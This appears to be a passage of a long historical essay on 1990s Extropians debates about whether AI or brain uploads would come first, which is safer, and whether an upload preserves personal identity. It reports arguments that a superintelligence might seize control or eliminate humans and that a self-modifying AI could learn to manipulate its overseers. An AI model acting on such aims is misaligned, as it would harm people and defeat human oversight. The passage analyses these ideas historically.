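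His remaining reason was that opponents of both technologies would hinder uploading more than AI. People could try to run an AI on a network of home computers linked by encrypted connections, but an uploading project would need either nanotechnology or a huge laboratory, which nobody could hide.

Den Otter hoped that people could still change the order. He thought that intelligence amplification by neurosurgery might progress rapidly, that AI might prove harder than it looked, and that uploading could become the most likely path if some leading AI researchers switched to it. Yudkowsky offered to help with amplification, but doubted that uploading would get ahead of AI no matter how many researchers switched to it.

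### How the forecasts have fared

The hardware arrived sooner than Moravec expected. In 2008 Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico, became the first to sustain 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, Hanson's figure for a brain. By 2020 a graphics card for home computers could perform the 3 x 10^13 that Moravec had allowed for a robot of the 2030s. Arithmetic operations are not quite the same as instructions, and both men may have set the figure for a brain too low. But in 2008 nobody knew how to program Roadrunner to think like a person. Hanson had predicted that the hardware would come before the software.

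Hanson was right to suspect that people might not manage to design a mind, but wrong about what would happen next. He had considered two ways to get the software, writing it with an understanding of intelligence or copying it from a brain without one. The systems that have since made the most progress were produced a third way, by training. Engineers write a fairly short program that adjusts billions of numbers until a network gets better at predicting text or completing tasks. They understand the training procedure well and the resulting network rather poorly, so copying a brain was not the only way to get a working program that nobody understood.

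Yudkowsky's argument about hardware has held up better than his examples, EURISKO and spreadsheets, which have not transcended. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on two graphics cards, and it beat every rival in a large image-recognition contest. Their basic training method had been well known since the 1980s. Much of the change since then was in computing power and the number of labelled pictures. Later systems also needed new ideas, but fewer than someone designing a mind would have needed.

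Yudkowsky preferred AI to uploads partly because he expected it to be clean and elegant, with an architecture that it could read and improve. He was mistaken, as trained networks are closer to Leitl's description of the brain as messy. The leading developers train them in very large data centres rather than on home computers, and these centres are at least as hard to hide as an uploading laboratory.

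Hanson continued to expect slow progress in AI. In a 2012 blog post, "AI Progress Estimate", and again in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he described asking experienced researchers how far their own subfields had come in the past 20 years. A typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way to human ability, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, he calculated, the rest would take two to four centuries. He expected the technologies for emulating a brain within about a century, so he still thought uploads would come first.

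This was better evidence than his 1994 impression, because researchers know their own past better than the future of the whole field. But he had asked only about a dozen people, and the calculation assumes that each subfield will keep advancing at its old pace through its own efforts. Instead, one family of methods spread through many subfields at once, and vision, translation and programming all advanced as developers trained larger networks on more data.

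METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks involve software. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4, a 2023 model, at about three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. This increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress needs centuries, though it does not show that AI can do every human job.

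Moravec was right that machines would advance without uploads, but they did not develop in the way he expected. He had thought that second-generation robots might become the largest industry on earth, but in 2020 they were still far from it. Computers learned to converse, write programs and draft contracts before any robot could do the housework in an unfamiliar home. He had himself noticed that reasoning was easier to imitate than perception and movement. But he wrongly supposed that computers could not reason broadly about everyday life until robots supplied descriptions of it, when people had already written billions of pages of them.

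None of the 1999 forecasts whose dates have passed proved correct. Drexler's assemblers did not arrive in 2015, so den Otter's uploads did not arrive in 2020. Yudkowsky's transcendent AI did not arrive in 2020 either, and the period to which he gave two-thirds of his probability ended in 2025 without it. But he was probably right that AI would come before uploads. The largest finished map of an adult brain's wiring is still that of a fly, and a map is only the first step toward an upload. For uploads to come first now, AI would have to stall for decades while brain science sped up. Yudkowsky expected AI to speed up brain science and produce the first faithful uploads.

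## Which did they think was safer to build first?

Den Otter thought AI was probably easier to achieve than uploading, so he argued that people should put extra effort into uploading and strongly discourage attempts to build conscious machines. On 22 July 1999 he told the list that creating a seed AI and hoping for its goodwill was "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He proposed instead that a group upload together, and he was surprised that such fierce individualists were ready to put themselves at the mercy of a machine.

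Brown replied the same day, saying that brain implants and neural interfaces would arrive long before uploading and would let people move into software gradually. Den Otter agreed, and said he had meant the whole range of such technologies. So he was arguing for IA, with uploading as its last stage, over machines that had never been human.

The next day another member, Paul Hughes, renamed the thread "IA vs. AI". In *IA vs. AI was*, Hughes (1999) sided with den Otter and said that this issue had alienated him from the Extropians more than any other. He did not believe that many AI researchers had people's interests at heart. Yudkowsky replied within an hour that a synchronised upload wasn't feasible, and invited Hughes to add him to the list of such researchers, since his "first allegiance is not to humanity". Den Otter held that the group's plan was the only real option for someone who valued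 his own existence, and that he would use an AI only after everything else had failed.

### Ten times better?

On 25 July Yudkowsky used probabilities to compare uploading with AI, in a passage Hughes quoted the next day. Yudkowsky put den Otter's chance of being among the first six people to upload at one in a billion, or six out of a world population of six billion. On extremely optimistic assumptions, he raised it to 1%. He put the chance that AIs would be benevolent at 10% on extremely pessimistic assumptions, and concluded that it was "10 times better to concentrate on AI".

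Yudkowsky compared the best case for den Otter's plan with the worst case for his own, but the two numbers measure different things. The 1% is den Otter's chance of getting a place among the first uploads, and the 10% is the chance that an AI treats everyone well. Even with a place, den Otter could die if the procedure failed or another upload killed him. He could also survive without one if the people who went first were kind. Yudkowsky had himself told den Otter that the second wave would be much safer if the first uploads were charitable.

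Suppose that uploads are as likely as AIs to be benevolent, at 10%, and that den Otter has a 1% chance of a place. If getting a place never saves him, he survives only when he misses out and the uploads are benevolent, a probability of 9.9%. If a place guarantees survival, the total is 10.9%. Both figures are close to the 10% chance he has with AI, so the factor of ten disappears.

Den Otter replied on 27 July that the group could have 600 or 6,000 members. If half of all serious transhumanists joined, he thought each would have a better than 1% chance, because almost nobody else would be interested. If the uploads kept the main parts of their personalities, he thought the altruists among them would protect ordinary people, and the others probably wouldn't risk a lethal conflict over it. If the uploads changed beyond recognition, humanity would be no worse off than with an AI. He put the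 chance of survival at better than 10% for everyone and up to 50% for the participants.

| Who and when | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 25 July 1999 | Den Otter is one of the first six uploads | One in a billion, at most 1% |
| Yudkowsky, 25 July 1999 | AIs are benevolent | At least 10% |
| Den Otter, 27 July 1999 | Any given person survives a mass upload by the group | Better than 10% |
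| Den Otter, 27 July 1999 | A member of the group survives it | Up to 50% |
| Yudkowsky, 28 July 1999 | SIs are benevolent (his own estimate) | 50% |

Den Otter's figures are chances of survival, so they don't contradict Yudkowsky's 1%. Yudkowsky accepted on 28 July that humanity might be no worse off with transformed uploads than with an AI, but he objected that a nuclear war or nanotechnology disaster would probably come before uploading. A fair comparison needs, for each plan, both the chance that the technology arrives before a disaster and the chance that the resulting minds spare people.

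On 1 August Yudkowsky wrote that his chance of developing AI before nanotechnology was falling "into the 30s". Multiplying that by his 50% chance that the AI would be benevolent gives the AI plan a 15 to 20% chance of success. He expected AI to arrive five years after nanotechnology, and uploading 25 years after nanotechnology. Uploading could be the safer choice only if the intervening years were much less dangerous than he thought, or if uploads were much more trustworthy than AIs.

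Den Otter and Yudkowsky later agreed on an estimate of the risk, but this did not settle their disagreement. In January 2000 den Otter said that, without hard data, one should assume a 50% chance of AIs causing human extinction. Yudkowsky answered, "That's good enough for me!"

In March 2000 den Otter asked where the figures of 30% for AI and 0.1% for uploading came from. Yudkowsky admitted he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air". For the 0.1%, he reasoned that only one upload could end up in control, so by symmetry each member of a group of a thousand had at most one chance in a thousand. He was again comparing the chance of ruling with the chance of living under a kind ruler. He asked den Otter whether he would prefer a guaranteed six-billionth of the solar system's mass or one chance in six billion of getting it all. The expected mass is the same, but almost anyone would prefer the certain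 share.

### What would a superintelligence want?

Hughes accepted the odds against getting a place but asked why AIs should be benevolent. Den Otter thought a rational superintelligence would care about people as little as people care about ants. He believed altruism and honour had evolved because humans were weak and had to cooperate. A superintelligence, he thought, would discard such feelings, notice that humans might one day produce competitors, and bring everything under its control.

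On 28 July, More joined the thread and objected that this treated one mind's gain as another's loss. By the same reasoning, he wrote, adults should keep children ignorant to avoid competing with them. He would welcome a rich and educated Africa because it would add ideas and goods to the world's output. Similarly, an SI that turned humans into uploads would have more partners to trade with. He didn't want total control even for himself, and thought that any being that wasn't omnipotent should benefit from trade.

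Den Otter replied that an SI could get by on its own and that cooperation was for "the weak and limited". An SI that met an obstacle could build more computing modules or try new ways of thinking, and being immortal, it had no need to hurry. It could also remove its own desire for company. He therefore put the value of peers at zero, then lowered it to "say, -1" because they might have hostile goals and would use resources the SI wanted.

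Yudkowsky agreed with most of this. He told another member, Phil Osborn, that cooperation has no inherent efficiencies, because two similar minds duplicate each other's processing.

More's examples are weaker than they look, because adults can't replace a child with a faster worker and Europe can't manufacture a substitute for Africa's population. An SI might be able to manufacture faster replacements for humans, and then it would trade with humans only as long as that was more profitable than using their land and energy for its own machines. But den Otter went too far in the other direction. Attacking a rival that might do harm is not always worthwhile, because an attack also has downsides. In November the writer Charlie Stross doubted that the competition would start soon. He argued that if Moravec was right about how little computing a human mind needs, there would be enough for everyone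 until the SIs had grown enormously, which might take many years.

Yudkowsky and den Otter disagreed about whether an SI would be selfish. Yudkowsky agreed that it would lose love, honour and the other feelings that make humans cooperate, but thought it would keep altruism, which he called "the default state of intelligence". He used the word to mean doing whatever is right, not being kind, and den Otter objected that the dictionary had another word for that. Yudkowsky argued that a goal such as "increase the power of anything that shares my aims" makes fewer assumptions than "increase my power", because the second singles out one mind for no reason. He thought selfishness needed extra machinery, which evolution had built into humans.

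Den Otter answered that some selfishness was required for everything else, since a dead mind achieves nothing. Yudkowsky argued that survival is useful for most goals but not all. For example, someone who wants to maximise human pleasure might sensibly die in a raid on opponents of that goal. He accused den Otter of moving from "useful for most goals" to "useful for every goal", and then to "the only rational goal".

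He was right about the logic, but den Otter didn't need to assume that survival was an ultimate goal. An AI whose goal is entirely unselfish, such as proving theorems, still has a reason to protect itself and gather resources, and people may be in the way. Steve Omohundro developed this point in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and Bostrom later called it instrumental convergence.

Yudkowsky's altruistic SI could also be dangerous to humans. He thought it might discover that eliminating them was right, and in that case he wouldn't object. He could therefore call altruism the default and still put the chance of benevolence towards people at 50%, though he wrote that his estimate was 10% on some days and 70% on others. He saw evidence from astronomy against both greedy and helpful SIs. If they were greedy, one from an older civilisation should already have consumed the Earth, and if they were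 helpful, one should have sent robots to help.

### Would a human mind stay sane?

Yudkowsky also claimed that an AI would be safer than an upload even for a completely selfish person. He argued that human minds had not evolved to tolerate changes to their architecture, so an upload that upgraded itself was far more likely to go insane. He said he would rather trust an AI than himself. In March he had explained that he would not trust any mind unless he could see its source code, and that he knew how motives worked in Elisson, an AI he had designed on paper.

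Den Otter saw no reason to trust an AI more than the flawed humans who programmed it. To test upgrades after uploading, he proposed running copies of himself much more slowly than his main self and trying different settings on them. He would then delete each copy or merge with it, adopt the settings that worked, and start again. He added that one could perhaps "surgically" remove the copies' free will. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed.

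The slow copies would be easy to control, but problems would take a long time to appear. A copy that runs at a thousandth of its owner's speed lives through one day while the owner lives through nearly three years. If a change took months of the copy's time to drive it mad, the owner would have to wait centuries to find out. A faster copy would give quicker results but be harder to stop.

In September Yudkowsky made a better argument against den Otter's plan. He wrote that if any of den Otter's motives survived his transformation into a Power, the same method could produce a reliably benevolent Power. If none survived, he didn't see why it mattered who the Power had started out as. Den Otter cared because he wanted to experience the transformation himself. He had also changed since he was two or five, and still considered himself the same person.

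### Could anyone enforce a simultaneous start?

The group had to upload together because its members couldn't trust one another. In March another list member, Michael Lorrey, had suggested choosing the first uploads with lie detectors and having them swear an oath of office. Den Otter answered that lie detectors would catch only bad liars, and that the most altruistic person might turn into a genocidal Power, or the reverse.

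Yudkowsky thought the plan had no chance of keeping millions of uploads at the same level of intelligence. Den Otter thought that simple, non-conscious AIs might keep them level for a while, but conceded that "sooner or later it's every upload for himself". He expected the resulting superintelligences to compromise or perhaps merge, and preferred even a fight between them to surrendering to an AI.

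Uploads that started out equal would not stay equal for long if they could improve themselves. If one doubled its abilities every ten days and another every eleven, the first would be twice as capable as the second after 110 days and about a thousand times as capable after three years. The difference in speed could come from luck or cheating, and each upload would have a reason to cheat before another did.

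In late November, Yudkowsky offered to run the uploading machinery for the group, start everyone at the same time and walk away. He also offered to be uploaded without being upgraded, so that he could act as a judge, or to write an AI to do the job. Den Otter thought Yudkowsky could hide anything in the AI's code, but called a specialised AI for uploading people an "elegant" compromise. This was a large concession, because the group had chosen uploading to avoid depending on an AI. By March 2000 Yudkowsky was arguing that uploads who wanted to avoid a war would need a "Sysop", a single AI that enforced rules on all of them.

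### Was it dangerous to wait?

Den Otter wanted to hold back AI until he could upload, and joked that stopping Yudkowsky from writing an AI wouldn't be hard. Yudkowsky compared den Otter's approach to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. He replied that killing him would only delay AI by a few years and would also remove someone working on intelligence enhancement.

Yudkowsky thought a delay would mainly allow more time for nanotechnology to destroy the world. In March he had given humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving, and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. The extra years meant little to him, but Den Otter objected that another decade mattered to anyone who expected to die at the end of it. Yudkowsky replied that humans had already lived a total of five trillion years, so another decade for six billion people would add about 1%.

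Their estimates of the danger differed because they had different weapons in mind. Den Otter said that nobody had fought a nuclear war in more than 50 years, and that terrorists hadn't used nuclear or biological weapons. The second claim was wrong, because in 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh infected 751 people in Oregon by putting salmonella in salad bars. Den Otter thought that many people would survive a nanotechnological war by fleeing into space or fighting back, but that a malevolent AI would kill everyone.

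Yudkowsky explained why the nuclear precedent might not apply to nanotechnology. Only two countries had enough nuclear weapons to damage the planet, and they had built their arsenals slowly and in view of each other. The weapons also couldn't reproduce. With mature nanotechnology, one person in a laboratory could have a complete arsenal within hours of developing the basic unit. If AI and nanotechnology were equally destructive, he preferred AI, because an AI could have a conscience.

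Yudkowsky's preference depended on which technology came first. If uploading came before AI, he wrote, he would be "a big uploading fan" and treat AI as a toy. He did not oppose IA as such, either. In *IA projects (was IA vs. AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) offered brain scans, his genes and his knowledge to anyone who planned to enhance intelligence by altering the brain, including Saddam Hussein and den Otter. He was 19, and believed that his own brain was the only known working example of such enhancement.

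Max More doubted that anyone could do much to change the relative speed of the two kinds of research, but he preferred augmentation. He thought some superintelligences might want to wipe people out, and that people should face them from a position of strength. He also wanted "to *become* something better", while Moravec, and perhaps Yudkowsky, seemed content to be succeeded by something better.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

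Jeff Davis, a list member, proposed running a new AI on limited hardware and adjusting its code until it gave the right answers. In August 1999 Yudkowsky replied that nobody could control an AI that modified itself, and that a more-than-human one would learn what to say to make people do what it wanted. But he had another reason for optimism, because he thought a bad AI would seldom become a serious threat. He argued that programmers foolish enough to give an AI distorted motives would not be skilled enough to make it powerful, and that such motives would stop it from reaching superintelligence.

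Yudkowsky later stopped believing that a sufficiently intelligent mind would inevitably do what was right, but he still thought selfishness was an evolved trait. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) treated benevolence as something that engineers have to design. It also kept a section called "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait", so he hadn't moved towards den Otter's view of what rational minds want. In December 2004 he wrote that he had been "so mistaken" about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences). That overstates his earlier confidence, since his 1999 posts gave benevolence even odds. He had thought it inevitable only that such a mind would do whatever was right, if anything was.

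In a 2008 essay, "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", Yudkowsky described realising that he could have destroyed the world if he had known how to build the AI he was planning. Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) contradicts both sides of the 1999 argument. Its orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make a mind selfish, as den Otter thought, or altruistic, as Yudkowsky had thought.

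The case for building uploads first is stronger if good values don't come with intelligence. Someone would then have to give an AI good values, whereas an accurate upload of a decent person has them from the start. In 1999 Yudkowsky thought this was a small advantage, because he expected an AI to find the right goals by itself. An upgrade could still destroy an upload's values.

### Later arguments about emulation first

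Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) examines three claimed advantages of building emulations before AI. Researchers might understand an emulation's abilities better than an AI's, emulations would inherit human motives, and progress from human level to superintelligence might be slower. Bostrom doubted that any of these advantages was as large as it seemed. People have often treated weaker groups badly, so human motives are only a limited guarantee of safety, and an imperfect emulation might not inherit them intact.

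Bostrom's main argument was that someone would still build an AI from scratch after emulations arrived, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and that the transition to emulations carries 10%. Emulation first is then safer only if it lowers the later risk from AI below about 22%, since the chance of avoiding catastrophe in both transitions would otherwise be no better than the 70% chance from going straight to AI. Emulation might lower the risk that far because fast emulated researchers could spend more thinking time on making AI safe. Bostrom thought it probably would lower the risk from AI, but he found it very unclear whether it would lower the total risk. He considered emulation first attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about ordinary humans' ability to manage AI.

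He saw a further danger in trying to speed up emulation. Researchers who understood parts of the brain might use them to build a brain-like AI before anyone could emulate a person. Such an AI would lack a particular person's values, and its makers might have copied mechanisms they didn't understand. So a project to build emulations first could produce a less safe kind of AI, and produce it sooner.

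Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg were more favourable to emulation in "Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?" (2013). They argued that it would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also thought emulations would be much more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computer security was so weak that thieves could easily steal processor time. Den Otter's group would have had the same weakness, since any member who could take over the others' hardware would have won.

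AI has since advanced without much help from brain science, so Bostrom's worry about brain-like AI matters less than it did. But emulation is now far behind AI. In 2023 the Foresight Institute, a technology organisation that Drexler co-founded, held a workshop in Oxford on whether researchers could speed up emulation enough to reduce the risk from AI.

### The 2026 reunion

In January 2026 More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More debated AI online. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reviews the recording from the viewpoint of a declared AI supporter. By then Yudkowsky believed that any superintelligence built with existing methods would cause human extinction, mainly because nobody can inspect a large language model well enough to know why it acts as it does. Such models lack the readable source code that had led him to trust AI more than uploads in 1999.

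He also proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would count it a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. This is much closer to den Otter's position on delay than to his own in 1999. He wanted to hurry then because he expected a nanotechnological war by 2015 and gave AI an even chance of being benevolent. The war never came, and he now puts the chance of benevolent AI far below even, so the same reasoning favours delay.

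Max More now emphasised the danger of doing without AI. He argued that ageing is killing everyone alive and that AI could help to stop it. In 1999 den Otter had thought that an extra decade of life was worth a delay, but More's argument implies that delay would cause deaths. Whether it would depends on how likely AI is to kill people first, and on how much sooner AI would cure ageing than researchers would without it.

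Yudkowsky demanded something close to certainty, while other participants wanted several layers of imperfect safeguards and hoped to build defences such as vaccines against engineered diseases. Mindplex also reports that Yudkowsky was sceptical of the suggestion that people might be safer if they augmented their own brains or merged with AI.

Yudkowsky still supports some kinds of IA. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for an international halt to superintelligence development and favour using the time to make humans more intelligent. Den Otter and Hughes had also wanted to hold back AI while people improved themselves, though den Otter hoped to end up as one of the first uploads.

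## Would you survive being uploaded?

Den Otter wanted to be among the first people to upload, but he refused to do it by scan. In an exchange with Yudkowsky in July 1999, he called scanning "utterly useless from the individual's point of view". His reason was the "copy paradox", the list's name for the worry that a scan produces a new person who only thinks he is the old one. Yudkowsky replied that this meant "No backups".

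Den Otter took the continuity view, which holds that a person survives only through an unbroken physical or mental process. On the pattern view, a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever something reproduces that pattern. The two sides could agree about everything the upload would say and do but still disagree about whether the person who was uploaded had died.

### Moravec's argument and Parfit's book

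In his 1986 essay, Moravec contrasted "Pattern Identity" with "Body Identity", the belief that a person is the stuff of a particular body. He imagined a matter transmitter that works like a fax machine for solid objects. It identifies each atom in a man's body and knocks it loose, and a receiver builds the same arrangement out of local atoms. If nobody turns the receiver on, the man is dead. If it is on, Moravec argued, the man survives, because he is the pattern, which passes from the old body through the beam to the new one without ceasing to exist. He rejected the conclusion that the machine always kills the man and that the receiver merely adds an impostor.

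Moravec compared a person to the message "I am not jelly", which is one message however many books contain it. But people are also processes, so two running copies soon become different people. He thought that killing one copy at the moment of arrival would destroy nobody, but that killing one after a year would be murder.

This is a good reply to Body Identity, but few of his opponents on the list held that view. Bodies replace their atoms all the time, and someone who accepts this can still insist that survival requires an unbroken process connecting the old atoms to the new. The transmitter reduces the man to a signal for a while, and Moravec assumed, without showing it, that the man survives as a signal.

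The British philosopher Derek Parfit had used a similar machine in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and reached a subtler conclusion. He argued that a person's existence consists of a brain, a body and a series of linked mental events, with no further fact such as a soul. Parfit used "connectedness" for direct links, such as remembering yesterday's breakfast or carrying out last week's plan. He used "continuity" for an overlapping chain of such links, so an old man can be continuous with a child whose life he has forgotten. The two, with the right kind of cause, make up what he called Relation R.

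Suppose a surgeon moves each half of a patient's brain into a separate body, and each half keeps the patient's memories and character. Both resulting people have Relation R to the patient. They can't both be identical to him, because they aren't identical to each other. Yet the patient has hardly suffered anything as bad as death, since transplanting either half alone would have counted as survival. Parfit concluded that Relation R, not identity, is what matters.

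Max More built his doctoral dissertation, *The Diachronic Self*, on this theory. The University of Southern California accepted it in 1995, and More (2014) put its summary back online in *Abstract*. In his account of what matters, Parfit held that any cause could be the right kind of cause for Relation R. More similarly argued that survival requires some causal connection between the earlier and later person, but that the cause need not be normal, reliable or even direct.

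This condition rules out accidental duplicates. The physicist Frank Tipler had claimed that a perfect emulation of you would be you even if someone built it 100 billion years from now, which the Australian novelist Damien Broderick called his "most absurd sophistry". On More's account, the emulation may be you if its builders worked from a record of you, but not if they ran through every possible brain until they happened on yours.

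List members cited the dissertation. Sean Hastings had read it by August 1996, when he asked More whether he was a "closet dualist". In October 1997 Gregory Sullivan recommended it for a website on the foundations of transhumanism, and in June 2000 a member who signed as altamira (2000) found it in a web search and told the others. More referred readers to its first two chapters in December 2000. But the best-known exchange on the subject, in the autumn of 1996, did not draw on it.

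### Clark's test and Broderick's question

The debate began with a claim by James Rogers, which Broderick quoted on 31 October. Rogers thought that an upload would contain his memories and thoughts, but that his own "thread of consciousness" would stay in his brain. In his view, uploading would only start a second thread that believed it was him.

Rogers said that people have memories, thoughts and feelings, but John Clark thought that people are those things. He called a person "an adjective", the way matter behaves when it is organised in a certain way. He wrote that saying a mind is in one brain is like saying that speed is in one racing car, so that a second car at the same velocity must have a different speed. The comparison shows that two brains could share a mind's properties. It is less reassuring to someone whose brain is about to be destroyed, just as a driver whose car is about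 to be crushed won't care that another car is going equally fast.

In *Upload Rehearsal*, Clark (1996) told a story to another member, Chris Hind, who feared that an emulation would be a fake. Clark claimed that he had vaporised Hind a week before with a gamma-ray laser that recorded every molecule of his brain. He had then rebuilt Hind from different atoms and, less than five minutes earlier, sat him down at his computer.

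On 4 November Clark turned this into a test. You get to know two people, and he takes them away and uploads them, one very gradually and the other instantly with the laser. You may then question and examine both uploads however you like. He argued that if the scientific method can find no difference between them, there is no difference.

Michael Lorrey replied that it made a great difference to the two people, because the one whom Clark had uploaded instantly was dead. When Clark asked for proof, Lorrey asked for proof in return, since Clark had given no evidence that the original's awareness would not stop. He asked whether Clark was sure enough to go through with it "this instant". Lorrey also thought the argument rather pointless, because the technology was so far off that neither of them knew enough to settle it, and he expected gradual methods to arrive first.

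Broderick gave a more precise answer the next day. He agreed that nobody could tell the uploads apart, but said that Clark was asking the question from an outsider's point of view. For the two people concerned, the question was whether they would agree to die so that someone could build an exact copy elsewhere. Broderick would not agree, and Clark (1996), in *Tipler and Uploading*, quotes his earlier remark that if offered a lethal injection in exchange for one perfect copy or a hundred, he would "mutter a very rude word and go home".

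Broderick was right about what the test can show. In December 2000, *Identity, copies, and survival* (More 2000) separated two meanings of "identical" that the thread had confused. Two things are qualitatively identical if they have all the same features, and numerically identical if they are one and the same thing. Two new coins from the same mint might pass every test for sameness, but they are still two coins, and melting one destroys it even if the other survives. Clark's test measures qualitative identity, but Lorrey was talking about numerical identity.

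But Broderick's question doesn't settle the matter either, because it only shows what people fear. Moravec had said in 1986 that people with recent backups would still fear death, as a leftover from the time when each person existed only once. Clark could add that the only evidence anyone has of surviving a night's sleep is the memories of the person who wakes up. Peter McCluskey asked why he should care whether a procedure that met his goals counted as death. He expected to replace himself with improved versions anyway, so that the McCluskey of 1996 would exist to a smaller extent each year, and he thought the yearly fractions would add up to a finite number. For example, if 98% of what was left remained after each year, the total would be 50 years.

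### Four cases

The two views give the following answers in their simplest forms.

| Case | Pattern view | Continuity view |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive scan | You survive as the upload | You die, and someone else wakes up |
| Gradual replacement while awake | You survive | You survive |
| Scan that leaves the original alive | At first, both are you | You are the original, and the upload is someone else |
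| Death, then a restart from a year-old backup | You survive but lose a year | You die |

Each column contains answers that its supporters dislike. For the continuity view, one such answer concerns gradual replacement. Chalmers imagines that doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain every month with circuits that do the same job. If no single replacement kills him, the wholly artificial Dave of month 100 is still Dave. But the doctors could make the same replacements over hours, minutes or seconds. Anyone who thinks slow replacement is safe and instant replacement is fatal has to say at what speed it becomes fatal, or accept that Dave can survive to a degree.

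Harvey Newstrom avoided the problem in November 1997 by objecting even to replacing the brain one neuron at a time. He pointed out that this too requires the ability to build a complete duplicate of the brain. His case is stronger if the surgeon keeps the old neurons, because someone could reassemble them and the original brain would wake up with an obvious claim to be the patient. But a person who rejects gradual replacement for this reason has given up uploading altogether.

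Sleep and coma raise a different problem, because they interrupt consciousness. More wrote in 2001 that he didn't know how anyone could believe in continuity of consciousness when people had survived a complete stop in neural activity. Surgeons sometimes cause such a stop deliberately by cooling the patient, who wakes up with his memories. A defender can answer that the brain stayed in place, and that this physical continuity was enough. Cryonicists have to say this, since a frozen brain has no mental process to continue. But gradual replacement discards the brain while keeping the mental process going, so an Extropian who wanted both cryonics and gradual replacement had to accept either kind of continuity as enough.

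Even that rule would make life dangerous for an upload. In May 2001 Finney asked Broderick whether, as an upload, he would worry that shutting down his program in one place and resuming it in another would kill him. Broderick said that nobody could know yet, and that the answer would depend on how the move felt from the inside. But it would feel like nothing, just as Clark's laser would. A message of July 2001 quotes a joke that one could kill an upload with "mv", the Unix command for moving a file. When the destination is on another disk, the command copies the file and then deletes the original.

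Den Otter's plan to test upgrades on slower copies of himself and delete the copies that went wrong had the same problem. If a copy of him would be a different person, he was proposing to create a series of people and kill most of them.

The pattern view is hardest to accept when the scan leaves the original alive. A sceptic asked Hanson whether he would still be alive if someone uploaded him and then shot his biological head off. According to Econlib's *I don’t want to achieve immortality through my work*, he replied, "I'd say that I just got smaller." The sceptic then asked why, if a person is whatever he defines himself as, he shouldn't define himself as his Y-chromosome and live for ages without cryonics. Hanson answered that there were limits to how people could define themselves.

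Newstrom asked Finney, who defended the pattern view, whether he would become Newstrom's slave, happy in the knowledge that his copy was free. Finney refused, because he wanted his copy to receive constant updates of his mental state, and said that a copy made even a few minutes earlier was "not good enough". Instead, someone should make the copy while he was unconscious, destroy the original and let the copy wake up, so that the original had no experience that the copy lacked. When Newstrom objected that the original would still be dead and the copy alive, Finney answered that there is no experience of being dead, and so no divergence. Newstrom complained that the procedure killed the only witness who would object to it.

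Finney's reply would not convince anyone who didn't already hold the pattern view. A man who dies in his sleep without a copy has no experience of death either, but he still loses his future. Finney had to assume that the copy's future was his own.

His constant updates are close to what Broderick would have accepted. Broderick admired Greg Egan's stories in which people carry an implanted crystal that mirrors every state of the brain until surgeons remove the brain. He said that he would go "kicking and screaming" into an ordinary matter transmitter, but would soon get used to one that kept him in perfect, continuous connection with his double. The two men agreed about the crystal but disagreed about whether the connection to it was necessary or only a way to keep the copy up to date.

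Supporters of the pattern view kept adding conditions to their acceptance of backups, even though backups should have been the view's great attraction. Leevi Marttila imagined jumping into a volcano just after copying himself and thought he would lose little beyond a detailed record of how dying feels, but he said that jumping a year later would be different. Max More disliked the idea of a copy made weeks before his death taking over his life, though he far preferred it to having no copy. He was more comfortable with newer backups.

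A year-old backup differs from its owner about as much as a patient who has lost a year of memories differs from his former self, and doctors don't regard such patients as dead. Similarly, More saw no difference between a 95% accurate copy and a revival from cryonic suspension with 95% fidelity. If that is right, his unease was about the lost weeks and the overlap with a living original, and a backup that stayed switched off until he died should have troubled him little, as he said himself.

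### How much of the pattern has to survive?

Cryonicists had argued over duplicates before the list began. In August 1991, Alcor's *Cryonics* printed "Leaf's Paradox", in which Jerry Leaf tried to show that copying oneself was self-defeating. His example was a man who wants to send a copy on a dangerous space mission. An exact copy has the same knowledge and wish to avoid danger, so it makes another copy to send instead, and so on until the universe runs out of material. The man can prevent this only by making copies that don't know copying is possible, and those are no longer copies of him.

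The regress depends on the man's beliefs. He plans to stay at home because he thinks the copy's death won't be his own, and the copy, who inherited that belief, refuses to go for the same reason. Someone who really held the pattern view could go himself and leave a recent backup at home.

In the same issue Thomas Donaldson continued a dispute with Merkle about whether a computer could run a person. Neurons connect directly, but in a machine that passes messages through switches, delays grow with the number of processors. Donaldson therefore expected that anyone who ported a brain would have to rewrite it considerably, which would raise "many problems of identity". He wrote that a simulation "would not be You but a simulated version of You". Merkle had appealed to the theorem that all general-purpose computers can compute the same things, so Donaldson offered to swap any computer Merkle owned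 for a used Apple II. Merkle replied in the October issue, and Donaldson answered in December.

A slower simulation could avoid the problem of slow messages, but the question about rewriting is a good one. Moravec welcomed rewriting. He told the story of the schoolboy Gauss, whose teacher asked him to add the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw that they formed 50 pairs, each with a sum of 101, and got 5,050 almost at once. Moravec thought a programmer could shorten a person's program in the same way and leave the person intact, because he believed the soul is in "the mathematical equivalence".

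But Gauss reached the right answer by skipping nearly all of the additions. If only the answers matter, a mimic that always says what you would have said is you, whatever happens inside it. Clark came close to accepting this when he wrote that anything that acts like him is him. If the steps also matter, defenders of the pattern view need to say which ones, and neither man did.

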